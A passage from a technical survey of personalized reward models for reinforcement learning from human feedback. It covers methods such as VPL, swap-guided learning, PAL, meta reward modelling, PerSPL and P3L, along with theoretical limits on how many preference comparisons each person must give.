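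*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that this happened to VPL on UF-P-4 with both language models and all three penalty strengths tested. No number in the user vector varied noticeably between users. With the smaller language model, VPL correctly predicted 57.0% of choices and the pooled reward model 57.1%.

They also tested the encoder directly by giving it a user's history and a copy with every choice reversed, which represents an imaginary user with opposite tastes. On Pets, when the smaller model worked properly, the mean of the user vector changed sign and the spread stayed the same. The larger model returned almost the same distribution for both users, so its output did not reflect either user's preferences.

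Kim and Kim's method, swap-guided preference learning, uses this observation to add a training penalty that is lowest when a reversed history gives the opposite mean and the same spread. The method also allows distributions more complicated than bell curves and lets the user vector change how strongly it affects the reward. It avoided collapse in every setting and raised accuracy on UF-P-4 to 61.6% with the smaller model and 62.2% with the larger one.

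Avoiding collapse does not guarantee useful personalisation, though. In one UF-P-2 setting, 88% of the numbers in VPL's user vector varied between users, but VPL's accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the pooled model. The swap-guided method reached only 63.3%. The encoder may have passed on information about users that did not help predict their choices.

A developer can also put a person's comparisons directly in the reward model's prompt, rather than compressing them into a vector, and train the model to predict that person's next choice. This design is simpler but has a similar weakness. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reversed the labels in these histories, so that every rejected response became the chosen one. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models still made some use of the histories. On UF-P-2, one model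 fitted 97% of its training comparisons with the histories and 48% without them. The researchers suspect that the models relied on cues such as which questions the person had been asked. In a constructed dataset, such cues can reveal the type of user without revealing anything about their choices.

Their remedy is to write each comparison directly into a small part of the network's parameters, kept separately for each user:

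$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \eta\, \mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{k}_+ - \mathbf{k}_-)^{\top}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{k}_+$ and $\mathbf{k}_-$ are the network's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected responses, $\mathbf{v}$ is a learned direction derived from the part of the network that computes the reward, and $\eta$ is the size of the update. When the network later scores a new response with summary $\mathbf{k}$, the update adds $\mathbf{v}$ in proportion to how much more $\mathbf{k}$ resembles the chosen response than the rejected one. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels exactly reverses the update, so the information about which response the person chose is not lost. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 points over the best alternatives and needs no separate fitting for each user.

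*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian pairwise merging, which also estimates a distribution over user vectors, but without training an encoder to produce it. The method starts with several language models that each specialise in a different reward. It uses a person's choices, and the scores those rewards give to the responses, to infer which weights on the rewards are plausible. It then merges the models in proportion to the average of the plausible weights. In simulations, the method's 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25, so its stated uncertainty was about right. But the simulated users followed the method's own assumptions about how people choose and how common each set of weights is. If real people don't fit those assumptions, the intervals could be too narrow.

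### A person as a point among prototypes

In a reward-feature model, someone who likes detail always prefers more of it, but most people have a limit. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model in 1950 that allows for this limit, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closest to it. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models.

A shared network places every response in a space where nearby responses are ones that people tend to regard as similar. The reward of a response is minus its squared distance from the person's ideal point. PAL does not let this point lie just anywhere. It learns a small number $K$ of prototypes from all the raters and makes each person's ideal point a weighted average of them:

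$$\mathbf{a}_h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{h,k}\,\mathbf{p}_k, \qquad w_{h,k}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{h,k} = 1$$

where $\mathbf{p}_k$ is a prototype and $w_{h,k}$ is the weight that person $h$ gives it.

Suppose only detail matters, scored from 0 to 4, with one prototype at each end. A person with weights of 0.75 on the low prototype and 0.25 on the high one has an ideal point of 1. Response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 2.5, so their squared distances from that point are 0.25 and 2.25. A's reward is higher by 2, and the person picks it about 88% of the time. Someone with the opposite weights has an ideal point of 3 and picks B about 88% of the time. They also prefer B to a response that scores 4, which no positive weight on detail could explain.

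The difference from a reward-feature model is smaller than it looks. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the position of a response in the space, and the network leaves the ideal point where it is, then

$$-\lVert \mathbf{u}-\mathbf{a}_h\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbf{a}_h\cdot\mathbf{u} - \lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{a}_h\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The first is a weighted sum of features, with the ideal point as the user vector. PAL adds the middle term, which is the same for every user and penalises extremes.

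A second version of PAL lets a person's tastes depend on the prompt. Each prototype is a network that takes a prompt and returns the direction in which responses get better. One prototype might favour brief answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for advice. A person's weights on the prototypes stay the same for every prompt.

In either version, adapting to a new person only requires estimating their $K$ weights. Before the person answers anything, the average of the training raters can serve as their ideal point. Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of PAL, that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes rather than the much larger number of dimensions in the space. However, the guarantee for training raters requires a number of raters on the order of the square of the number of dimensions, which is about a million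 people for a space with 1,000 dimensions. PAL may need far fewer in practice.

In the best-known result, which uses summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 91.6% of unseen users' choices after 10 comparisons from each, while an ordinary DPO model predicted 55.4%. The posts and summaries were real, but the dataset's creators had replaced the original choices with simulated ones based on length. Most of the simulated users always preferred the longer summary, and the rest always preferred the shorter one. PAL used two prototypes, so it only needed the 10 comparisons to identify which group a user belonged to. On real choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues found that PAL beat the best earlier model even with a single prototype, which cannot represent differences between people. They suspect that the strict guidelines given to raters had removed most of the disagreement.

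PAL therefore makes the strong assumption that everyone is a mixture of a few typical people. In the example above, it cannot assign anyone an ideal point of 5, however many comparisons they give, because no average of 0 and 4 is that high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of people arrive.

### A starting point close to everyone

When a person has made only a few comparisons, the fitted reward depends heavily on where the fitting starts. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses training to find a good starting point. Its method, meta reward modelling, gives each person a weighted combination of shared base reward functions, much like reward features, but trains these functions to perform well after a small amount of adaptation.

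The procedure has two loops and splits each training rater's comparisons into two sets. In the inner loop, every rater begins with the same weights $\mathbf{w}_0$ and takes a gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the first set:

$$\mathbf{w}_h = \mathbf{w}_0 - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\mathbf{w}_0;\, S_h)$$

Here $S_h$ is the first set and $\alpha$ controls the size of the step. The outer loop then measures how well the adapted weights $\mathbf{w}_h$ predict the second set, and changes both $\mathbf{w}_0$ and the base functions to improve those predictions. Because the step doesn't use the second set, a starting point that causes overfitting leads to poor predictions on that set. For a new person, the method takes one or a few steps of the same kind from the learned $\mathbf{w}_0$.

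The outer loop also determines how much the model infers from one answer. Suppose the starting weight on warmth is 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a person chooses a response that scores 1 higher for warmth. The step raises the weight to 0.25, and the model gives a 56% chance that the person would make the same choice again. If the base function gave scores twice as large, the gap in warmth would be 2, the weight would rise to 0.5, and the chance would be 73%. Training can therefore enlarge the base functions, so that each step changes the predictions more, if one answer is a good guide to a person's other choices, or shrink them if answers are mostly noise.

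This approach assumes that a short step in the right direction can take the common starting point close to anyone's tastes. It will work poorly for people whose tastes are far from that point, and minimising the average loss does little to help them. Cai and colleagues therefore give more weight in the outer loop to raters whose choices remain hard to predict after adaptation. They set a threshold at the median loss. A rater whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. High loss can also mean that a person answers carelessly, in which case the extra weight goes to noise.

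Cai and colleagues tested on PRISM how much the meta-learned starting point contributes. When they fitted each person's weights without meta-learning, the model predicted 63.1% of unseen users' choices, compared with 64.2% for a pooled reward model. With meta-learning it predicted 64.9%. More than half of that 1.8-point improvement only made up for the accuracy lost by fitting weights to too little data, and the gain over the pooled model, which ignores who the person is, was 0.7 points. Using more than two base functions brought no noticeable benefit. Giving extra weight to difficult raters raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of unseen users from 37.2% to 37.9%. These figures are below 50% partly because the group was selected for low accuracy, and with only a few test conversations per person, some people get a low score by chance.

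### Extra training from unlabelled responses

Comparisons are scarce because a person has to make them, but a language model can generate any number of responses. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pool of responses that nobody has judged. In a process called pseudo-labelling, the reward model predicts which of them a particular person would like, then trains on its most confident predictions as if the person had supplied them.

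Each prompt in the pool has only one response, so there is no other response to compare it with. To call a response good for a person, the model needs a threshold that works for all prompts. Ordinary reward models do not provide one, because adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as in the earlier example of tax questions and poems.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two comparisons. On the first prompt, the chosen response scores 101 and the rejected one 100. On the second, the scores are 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly. But if we compare each chosen response with each rejected one across both prompts, one of the four pairs is ranked wrongly, because the chosen response that scores 1 falls below the rejected response that scores 100. A threshold of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both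 responses to the second bad.

Their solution is to add a penalty on the average score of each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)}{2}\right)^{2}\right]$$

If training could reduce this penalty to zero, both pairs would have scores of 0.5 and −0.5. All four contests would then have the correct winner, and a threshold of 0 would separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. In practice, the penalty has a small weight, and the network has to learn a scale that also works for prompts with no comparisons.

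Centring makes the average pair the zero point for every prompt, so a positive score means the person would probably prefer the response to a typical alternative for that prompt. Centred scores do not measure whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. They are still sufficient for pseudo-labelling, provided the responses in the pool are similar in quality to those in the comparisons.

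The next step, calibration, converts scores into probabilities separately for each person. Suppose someone has made three comparisons, in which the chosen responses score 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1 and the rejected ones 0.1, −0.2 and −0.6. PerSPL treats chosen responses as ones and rejected responses as zeros, and finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. The only scores out of order are −0.1, which was chosen, and 0.1, which was rejected, so the method gives both the average, 0.5. The estimated probability that this person would choose a response is then 0 for scores up to −0.2, 0.5 between −0.1 and 0.1, and 1 from 0.4 upwards.

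With a confidence threshold of 0.8, an unlabelled response that scores 0.6 becomes a positive example for this person, one that scores −0.5 becomes negative, and one that scores 0 is left out. Another person's curve may label the same responses differently. The reward model then retrains from scratch on both the real comparisons and the pseudo-labels. Training pushes the scores of positive examples above the point where the person's curve reaches 0.5, and the scores of negative examples below it. The improved model produces new pseudo-labels, and the cycle repeats.

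The pseudo-labels come from the model's own predictions, so they add no new information from the person. Training on them can help the model apply what it has learned consistently across many more responses, but it can also reinforce the model's mistakes. In an experiment on two datasets, the unlabelled responses lowered accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. The gain with centring was between 0 and 0.6 points for unseen users, who had as few as 10 comparisons on one of the datasets. PerSPL had the highest average accuracy in its developers' comparison with seven other methods, but the unlabelled data seem to help least for the people with the shortest histories.

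The source of the unlabelled responses also matters. In a test on simulated users with a fifth of their choices reversed, unlabelled responses added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the comparisons, and 0.7 points when they all came from different models. Like LoRe, PerSPL assumes that each person can be represented as a blend of a few shared rewards, and the unlabelled data do not relax that assumption.

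### Learning from a crowd without names

Training any of these methods requires data that shows which comparisons came from the same rater. Many datasets lack this information, either because it was never recorded or because it was removed to protect privacy. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference, which seems to rule out learning types of user from such data.

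*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by looking for the main ways in which the compared behaviours differ, rather than for types. Each new user's answers then show which of these differences matter to that user. The method, P3L, is for simulated robots and vehicles. A network first learns to summarise each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers, without using anyone's choices. For every comparison, P3L subtracts the rejected behaviour's summary from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most.

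A direction might run from slow driving to fast driving. Since one person may want speed and another caution, P3L keeps both the direction and its reverse as candidate rewards. When a new user answers some questions, each candidate $\mathbf{w}_i$ gets a weight

$$k_i \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot \mathbf{d}\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected behaviours in one of the user's answers, and the weights add up to 1. In other words, the weight is proportional to the typical probability that the candidate gives to the user's actual choices. Suppose that "faster" gives each choice a probability of 0.9 and "slower" gives 0.1, while "keep right" and "keep left" both give 0.5. The weights are 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25. The last two cancel out because they point in opposite directions, so the user's reward favours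 speed and is indifferent to lanes. Since the formula takes an average, ten such answers give the same weights as one. More answers make the estimate less sensitive to a single mistake, but they do not make the method more confident.

The crowd's choices have little effect on the directions. Reversing a choice changes the sign of a difference but not its size, so the spread around zero stays the same along every direction. Principal component analysis normally measures spread around the average, and the choices affect it only by shifting that average. P3L is therefore compatible with the proof that anonymous choices cannot reveal hidden groups. It assumes that the largest differences between behaviours are the ones people care about. If people disagreed strongly about something subtle, such as how smoothly a robot arm moves, its direction might not be among the few the method keeps.

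The test environments suited this assumption because each simulated user had one clearly distinct goal, such as reaching one of four targets. In that task, the anonymous version of P3L predicted 93.5% of new users' choices, compared with 54.7% for a single pooled reward and 52.0% for VPL, which used rater labels. A version of P3L with rater labels, which learns to give similar summaries to behaviours that the same rater preferred, predicted 93.0%, about the same as the anonymous version. Kalra and colleagues report that VPL's encoder collapsed in some of the more complex control tasks.

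Rater labels mattered much more in a simulated kitchen where users wanted a robot to do one of four jobs, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. P3L predicted 78.4% of choices with the labels and 72.2% without them, but the gap was much larger when Kalra and colleagues trained a policy on each user's estimated reward. The robot then did the job the user wanted in 66% of attempts with labels and 5% without them.

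## How few comparisons per person are too few?

Personal reward models use other people's answers to fill the gaps in one person's answers. Theorists find the limits of this approach by comparing the number of answers with the number of unknowns. Some of these limits hold for any learning method, however large the network.

### One person alone

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. Ten comparisons can produce 1,024 sets of answers. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, each user liked or disliked each of 13 qualities, which makes 8,192 types of user. A method given ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 of these types, so if all types are equally common, it will identify a user's type correctly at most one time in eight. Telling all the types apart takes at least 13 answers, and 13 are enough only if every question splits the remaining types in half.

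Identifying a person's type takes more answers when those answers are noisy. If a person picks the response with the higher reward only 73% of the time, each answer carries about 0.16 bits of information, and doing so reliably takes at least 80 answers. It takes fewer if we know how common each type is in the population. If each quality has a 70% chance of being liked, some types are much more common than others, and the minimum without noise falls from 13 answers to an average of about 11.5.

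Predicting someone's choices is easier than identifying their type, because a model that gets most of a person's tastes right will predict most of their choices. That is how the reward-feature model could reach 70.5% accuracy with ten comparisons.

The number of bits in an answer also doesn't determine what the answer is useful for. In *Simple Surveys* (2019), a yes-or-no question and a pairwise comparison each carried one bit in theory and took about the same time to answer. Pairwise comparisons predicted individuals' other comparisons very well but were consistently the worst at predicting those of the whole group. Yes-or-no questions were the worst at predicting individuals' comparisons but among the best at predicting the group's.

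A second way to count is to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Suppose a person's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that $d$ comparisons determine the weights if the differences between the responses point in $d$ independent directions. But this requires the exact probability of each choice, which a single answer indicates only roughly. With 32 features, a person would have to judge at least 32 suitable pairs, several times each. The Llama model described earlier summarises a response in 4,096 numbers, which would require at least 4,096 comparisons, more than anyone is likely to make to personalise a chatbot.

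### What pooling saves

The earlier example of a film service had 1,000 users, 10,000 films and ten features, so 110,000 numbers described everyone's tastes. That is 110 numbers per user. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, proved that the comparisons needed follow nearly the same count. If $r$ features explain everyone's scores, the number of comparisons needed from each user is about

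$$r\left(1+\frac{\text{number of items}}{\text{number of users}}\right)$$

No method can guarantee good predictions with far fewer, and one that they analyse succeeds with this many multiplied by some logarithmic factors. With ten features and 10,000 items, the formula gives:

| Users | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1 |

The comparisons needed to learn about the items are shared among all users, so with a million users each person's share is negligible. The other $r$ comparisons per person never shrink, because nobody else's answers can supply a person's own ten weights. Pooling still requires far fewer comparisons than modelling each user in isolation, which would take about 920,000 per user in this example by Park and colleagues' estimate.

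These figures show how the requirement grows, but they can't tell you exactly how many comparisons to collect. With 10,000 users and 10,000 items, the logarithmic factors multiply the number of comparisons that suffices by about 98, and the proof leaves a further constant unspecified. The lower limit is for the worst case, so some populations may need fewer comparisons. The guarantee covers average error over all users and items, so a few people with unusual tastes could still get poor predictions. It also assumes that the comparisons are spread fairly evenly over the items.

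For a chatbot, a network computes the features instead, and no simple formula gives the number of comparisons needed to train it. But if the trained network computes ten features, each new person still has ten unknown weights.

One way to reduce how much must be learned about each person is to assume that people come in a few types. If there are eight known types, three bits are enough to identify a person's type. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how to find the types as well. For each user, their method scores each item by its wins minus its losses. It then groups users with similar scores and fits one Bradley-Terry model to each group. With 1,000 items, each user has 499,500 possible pairs but only 1,000 scores, so the scores are much less noisy than the raw comparisons.

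The guarantee covers almost all users. If the types are equally common and there are at least as many users as items, it requires about $r^2$ comparisons per user for $r$ types, again times logarithmic factors. With eight types, that is about 64 comparisons per user before those factors, far more than the three bits needed to identify a user's type once the types are known.

### When unlimited users reveal nothing

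Adding users can also fail to help at all. PAL, the ideal-point method described earlier, measures how close a response is to a person's ideal by ordinary distance in a space a network has learned. Suppose instead that the right measure of distance is unknown. For example, people might all agree that a factual error makes a bigger difference than an extra sentence, but the system hasn't been given how much bigger.

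Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the position of a response and $\mathbf{a}_h$ the ideal point of person $h$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The squared distance between them is

$$\rho(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{a}_h)^2 = (\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{a}_h)^\top M\,(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{a}_h)$$

where $M$ is a table of weights that everyone shares. It sets how much each feature counts and how features interact. Because the table is symmetric, it contains $d(d+1)/2$ separate numbers, which is 55 when $d$ is 10.

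Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, worked out how many answers it takes to find both the table and the ideal points. To make the problem as easy as possible, they first suppose that each answer reveals the exact gap between the two squared distances, which is far more than a choice reveals. For responses at $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{u}'$, the gap is

$$\mathbf{u}^\top M\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}'^\top M\mathbf{u}' + (\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}')\cdot\mathbf{v}_h, \qquad \mathbf{v}_h = -2M\mathbf{a}_h$$

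Each answer is therefore one linear equation in the entries of $M$ and $\mathbf{v}_h$. With ten features, $K$ users have $10K$ unknowns of their own and share another 55, so together they must give at least $10K + 55$ answers. A single user would have to give 65 answers, 11 users would have to give 15 each, and 55 users would have to give 11 each. With enough users, learning the shared distance requires almost no extra answers from each of them, but everyone still has to give the ten answers that locate their own ideal point.

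If each user gives only ten answers, $K$ users supply $10K$ equations for $10K + 55$ unknowns, so the shortfall is 55 however many users there are. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) proved in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that with $d$ or fewer comparisons from each user, every possible table $M$ fits the data perfectly, even with infinitely many users. The answers therefore do not narrow down the shared distance at all.

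An example with one feature shows why. Suppose responses differ only in warmth, and their reward is minus $m$ times the squared distance from a person's ideal warmth, where $m$ is unknown but the same for everybody. Someone compares responses with warmths of 0 and 1, and we learn that the warmer one's reward is exactly 1 higher. If $m$ is 1, this person's ideal warmth is 1. If $m$ is 4, it is 0.625. Both explanations fit the comparison perfectly, but if the person then had to choose between warmths of 0 and 1.5, they would choose 1.5 if $m$ is 1 and 0 if $m$ is 4.

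Adding a million people who answer one question each would not help determine $m$, because each person has their own ideal point, which can be adjusted to fit any value of $m$. A second answer from the same person would help, because the difference in reward between the two new responses can depend on $m$. If the person also compares responses with warmths of 0 and 2, the rewards are equal if $m$ is 1, but the warmer response's reward is 6 lower if $m$ is 4.

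With ten features, the same thing happens with ten answers. For any guess at $M$, a person's ten answers give ten equations for the ten coordinates of their ideal point. These equations have a solution if the items are in general position, meaning that the differences between the compared responses are linearly independent. Almost every finite set of items satisfies this condition.

The theorem places no restrictions on people's ideal points, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose that $m$ is 1 and everyone's ideal warmth is 1. A random half of users compare warmths of 0 and 1, and the other half compare 2 and 3. A developer who wrongly assumed that $m$ is 4 would infer an ideal warmth of 0.625 for the first half and 2.125 for the second. Random halves of a population should not differ like that, so the developer would have good reason to reject the guess. This reasoning isn't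 available under the theorem's assumptions, because people's tastes could depend on which questions they happened to get. In practice, a developer who assigns questions at random could learn something about the shared distance from fewer answers. If users gave plain choices instead of exact gaps, the developer would also need further assumptions about how tastes are distributed.

### Asking each person about a narrow range

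Wang and colleagues show that one more answer per person can be enough. Eleven answers from each of 55 users can determine the whole ten-feature distance, if the questions are well chosen and the answers again give exact gaps.

If people won't give 11 answers, a developer can ask each of them about one narrow group of responses. If the responses in a group differ in only $r$ directions, $r+1$ answers from each of $r(r+1)/2$ users can determine the shared distance within the group. For two directions, that means three answers from each of three users. A person's ideal point may lie outside the group, but some point inside it always leads to the same choices between the group's members. Other people answer questions about other groups, and the method combines the results into the full distance. There must be enough groups to cover all the unknowns, which means at least 55 if there are ten features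 and each group varies in a single direction.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated users who made noisy choices. With ten features and 80 single-direction groups, even two comparisons per user were enough to recover the distance fairly well. The method also worked with items that only roughly fitted their groups, but it could become inaccurate as the fit got worse.

However, this approach recovers only the shared distance. Someone who answers two questions about one group reveals where their stand-in point lies in that group, but little about their other tastes. Even when the distance is known, the number of answers needed to locate a person's ideal point grows in proportion to the number of features.

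Some of these assumptions may not carry over to neural reward models. The theorem assumes that the positions of the responses are known and allows any table of weights. A neural network also learns the positions, and it usually starts from a language model that already places some responses close together and others far apart. This knowledge doesn't come from users' comparisons, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Designs such as PAL also restrict where ideal points can lie. With two prototypes, only one number per person is unknown, however many dimensions the space has. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't prove that a neural reward model must fail when each person gives only a few answers. But the way around the theorem may not carry over either, since real responses are unlikely to fall neatly into groups that vary in only a few directions.

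### More raters, or more answers from each?

A developer who can afford 10,000 comparisons might conclude from this that it is better to collect many from each rater. Barreto and colleagues derived an error bound that seems to recommend the opposite. Let $m$ now be the number of raters and $n$ the number of comparisons from each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its true average loss in the population is at most

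$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much it varies between one rater's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. If these are 0.04 and 0.01, for example, and $\delta$ is 0.05, a budget of 10,000 comparisons gives:

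| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each rater makes only one. Collecting more comparisons from the same people lowers it only slightly. With 100 raters, even unlimited comparisons from each would lower the bound only from 0.043 to 0.042, because 100 people are still a small sample of the population.

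This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the bound limits the gap between training loss and true loss, and that gap can be small even when both are high. A model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning has a loss of 0.69 before scaling, both on the training data and in the population. The gap is zero, but the model predicts no one's preferences better than chance.

A second bound from Barreto and colleagues compares the model that training selects with the best model available. It seems closer to a guarantee of good personalisation, but it weakens as the range of possible models grows. If every person can have a completely separate reward, the term that measures this range can grow in proportion to the number of people. Barreto and colleagues also draw raters with replacement, so the same person can be drawn more than once. If a developer draws 10,000 times from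 a population of 1,000 and asks one question per draw, each person answers about ten. In a population of millions, hardly anyone would answer twice, so almost no two comparisons would share a rater label and the labels would be practically useless.

The two results therefore apply to different aims. A developer who wants to know how well a model serves the population should recruit many raters. To learn what any one rater wants, or how one person's answers relate to each other, the developer needs several answers from the same person.

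### Which raters are different enough

The mix of raters matters as well as their number. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* makes the earlier point about user diversity precise for rewards that are weighted sums of shared features. It measures regret, the reward a user loses when the system doesn't pick that user's best response. If users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If they aren't, total regret for every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

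Users are diverse enough when their weights cover every direction in which an error about the features could change someone's best response. Suppose every user's weights on detail and warmth are proportional to (−1, 0.5). Adding one unit of detail and two of warmth then leaves everyone's reward unchanged, so their choices can't reveal whether the network has that combination of features right. A single user with weights (1, 0.5) would notice the change. Covering all directions is sufficient but not always necessary, because an error that never changes anyone's best response does no harm by this measure.

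The penalty for too little diversity is mild in that logarithmic growth is slow. The logarithm only doubles between a thousand interactions and a million. We can learn little from the result about people with short histories. It assumes a fixed set of users who keep returning, and a clear gap between each user's best response and the next best. In the main simulation, ten users took part in 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 each. Regret had levelled off by the halfway point, after about 20,000 comparisons per user. The theorem explains what kind of group lets a system learn the shared features, but it gives no minimum number of answers for a newcomer.

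### Asking the same question again

Developers who only want the average reward in a population need much less feedback from each person. However, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* and other work showed that one anonymous comparison each is not enough. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) asked how many times each user must judge the same pair on the same task to rank AI models by average reward.

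In the noisy version of the college-aid example, a population where some students badly need the grant information gave the same data as one where everyone mildly prefers to leave it out. The two populations give different data if each student judges the pair twice. In the first, 26% of students choose the grant answer both times, because low-income students nearly always choose it, compared with 17% in the second.

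If each person answers the same comparison $d$ times, the data determine only the averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^d$ across people, where $p$ is a person's chance of choosing the first option. The reward gap between the options is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is not a polynomial in $p$. So for any fixed $d$, two populations can give identical data even though their average rewards rank the options in opposite orders. The difference between their averages shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, so the number of repeats needed to detect a difference of $\Delta$ in average reward is proportional to $\log(1/\Delta)$.

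The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how a developer combines the answers. A simple approach is to estimate each person's reward gap, limit it to the possible range and average the results. This can require a number of repeats proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, because limiting the estimates understates strong preferences, and averaging over more people doesn't remove that error. A better estimate for someone who chose the first option $W$ times out of $d$ is proportional to $H_W - H_{d-W}$, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1k$ and $H_0 = 0$. This estimate is still crude for any one person, but the errors largely cancel when averaged across people. Another method chooses the number of repeats at random for each person. In one simulated test, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task on average, although a few people had to answer many more.

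Even a few repeated comparisons can be a lot to ask of volunteers. Aiyer and Shao note that by January 2024 the public comparison site LMArena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and most of those votes were not repeats of the same question. The theory also assumes that rewards have known upper and lower limits. If the strongest possible preference leads to the same choice 73% of the time, each extra repeat cuts the unavoidable error to about a quarter of its previous size. If that figure is 99.3%, each repeat cuts the error by only about 15%, because such consistent answers reveal little about how strong the preference is.

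Saravanan and colleagues also use repeats to measure lasting disagreement. Without repeats, if 70% of anonymous answers favour one response, their measure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. Fixing its value takes many people, but each only has to answer twice. In their simulation, 512 ordinary answers per question, at most 64 repeated pairs and at most 64 answers that allowed people to abstain were enough to decide correctly whether to average, personalise or ask again. Their theorem requires about 36,000 ordinary answers and 9,000 repeated pairs to guarantee the right decision with 95% confidence on a single question like those. Formal guarantees can require a hundred times more data than is needed in practice, so other numbers proven sufficient in this field may also be much larger than necessary.

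### Choosing among three or more

A question can also yield more information if it offers more than two responses. Choosing one of three responses gives up to 1.58 bits, and ranking all three gives up to 2.58. Ranking nine responses, as some of InstructGPT's contractors did, gives 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits, because most of the pairs follow from the others.

Offering each person three options instead of two can distinguish a population with opposing preferences from one that chooses at random. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which half the people have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If each person judges one pair, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Now suppose that half of users have a weight of 1 on warmth and half have −1, and each person chooses once among options with warmths of −2, 0 and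 2. About 44% will choose each extreme and 12% the middle, whereas people choosing at random would pick each option a third of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that, given enough people, one choice among three options from each person determines the whole distribution of reward weights in the population. The theorem requires the rewards to be weighted sums of known features, the options to vary enough in every direction, and people's tastes to be unrelated to the options they see. It also requires extreme weights to be rare enough, as they are in most standard distributions.

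They tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user gave one answer, and the method had to discover the types and train a model for each. The accuracy of the best model for each personality was:

| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
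| True types known, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but it left most of the gap to the models trained with the true types. Estimating a distribution well from a realistic amount of data is much harder than identifying it in principle with unlimited users.

Knowing how preferences are distributed across people makes a particular person's next answer more informative, although it doesn't show where that person falls in the distribution. If we know that everyone's weight on warmth is either 1 or −1, one choice between options with warmths of 0 and 2 identifies a person's weight with 88% confidence. Without that knowledge, the same choice would leave a wide range of weights plausible.

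Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *MoPLEx* that having each person rank three options is not always enough to identify the types in a population. Suppose a population has two equally common types. One ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, D, C. In a second population, the two equally common types rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of any three of these responses look the same in both populations. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no set of three responses contains both pairs. Having each person rank all four would reveal the difference, and so would having each person make two comparisons, A with B and C with D.

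This fits with the theorem of Chidambaram and colleagues because they assume known features, which connect different questions. If A is warmer than B and C is warmer than D, the same weight on warmth applies to both choices. Li and colleagues' example has no such connection.

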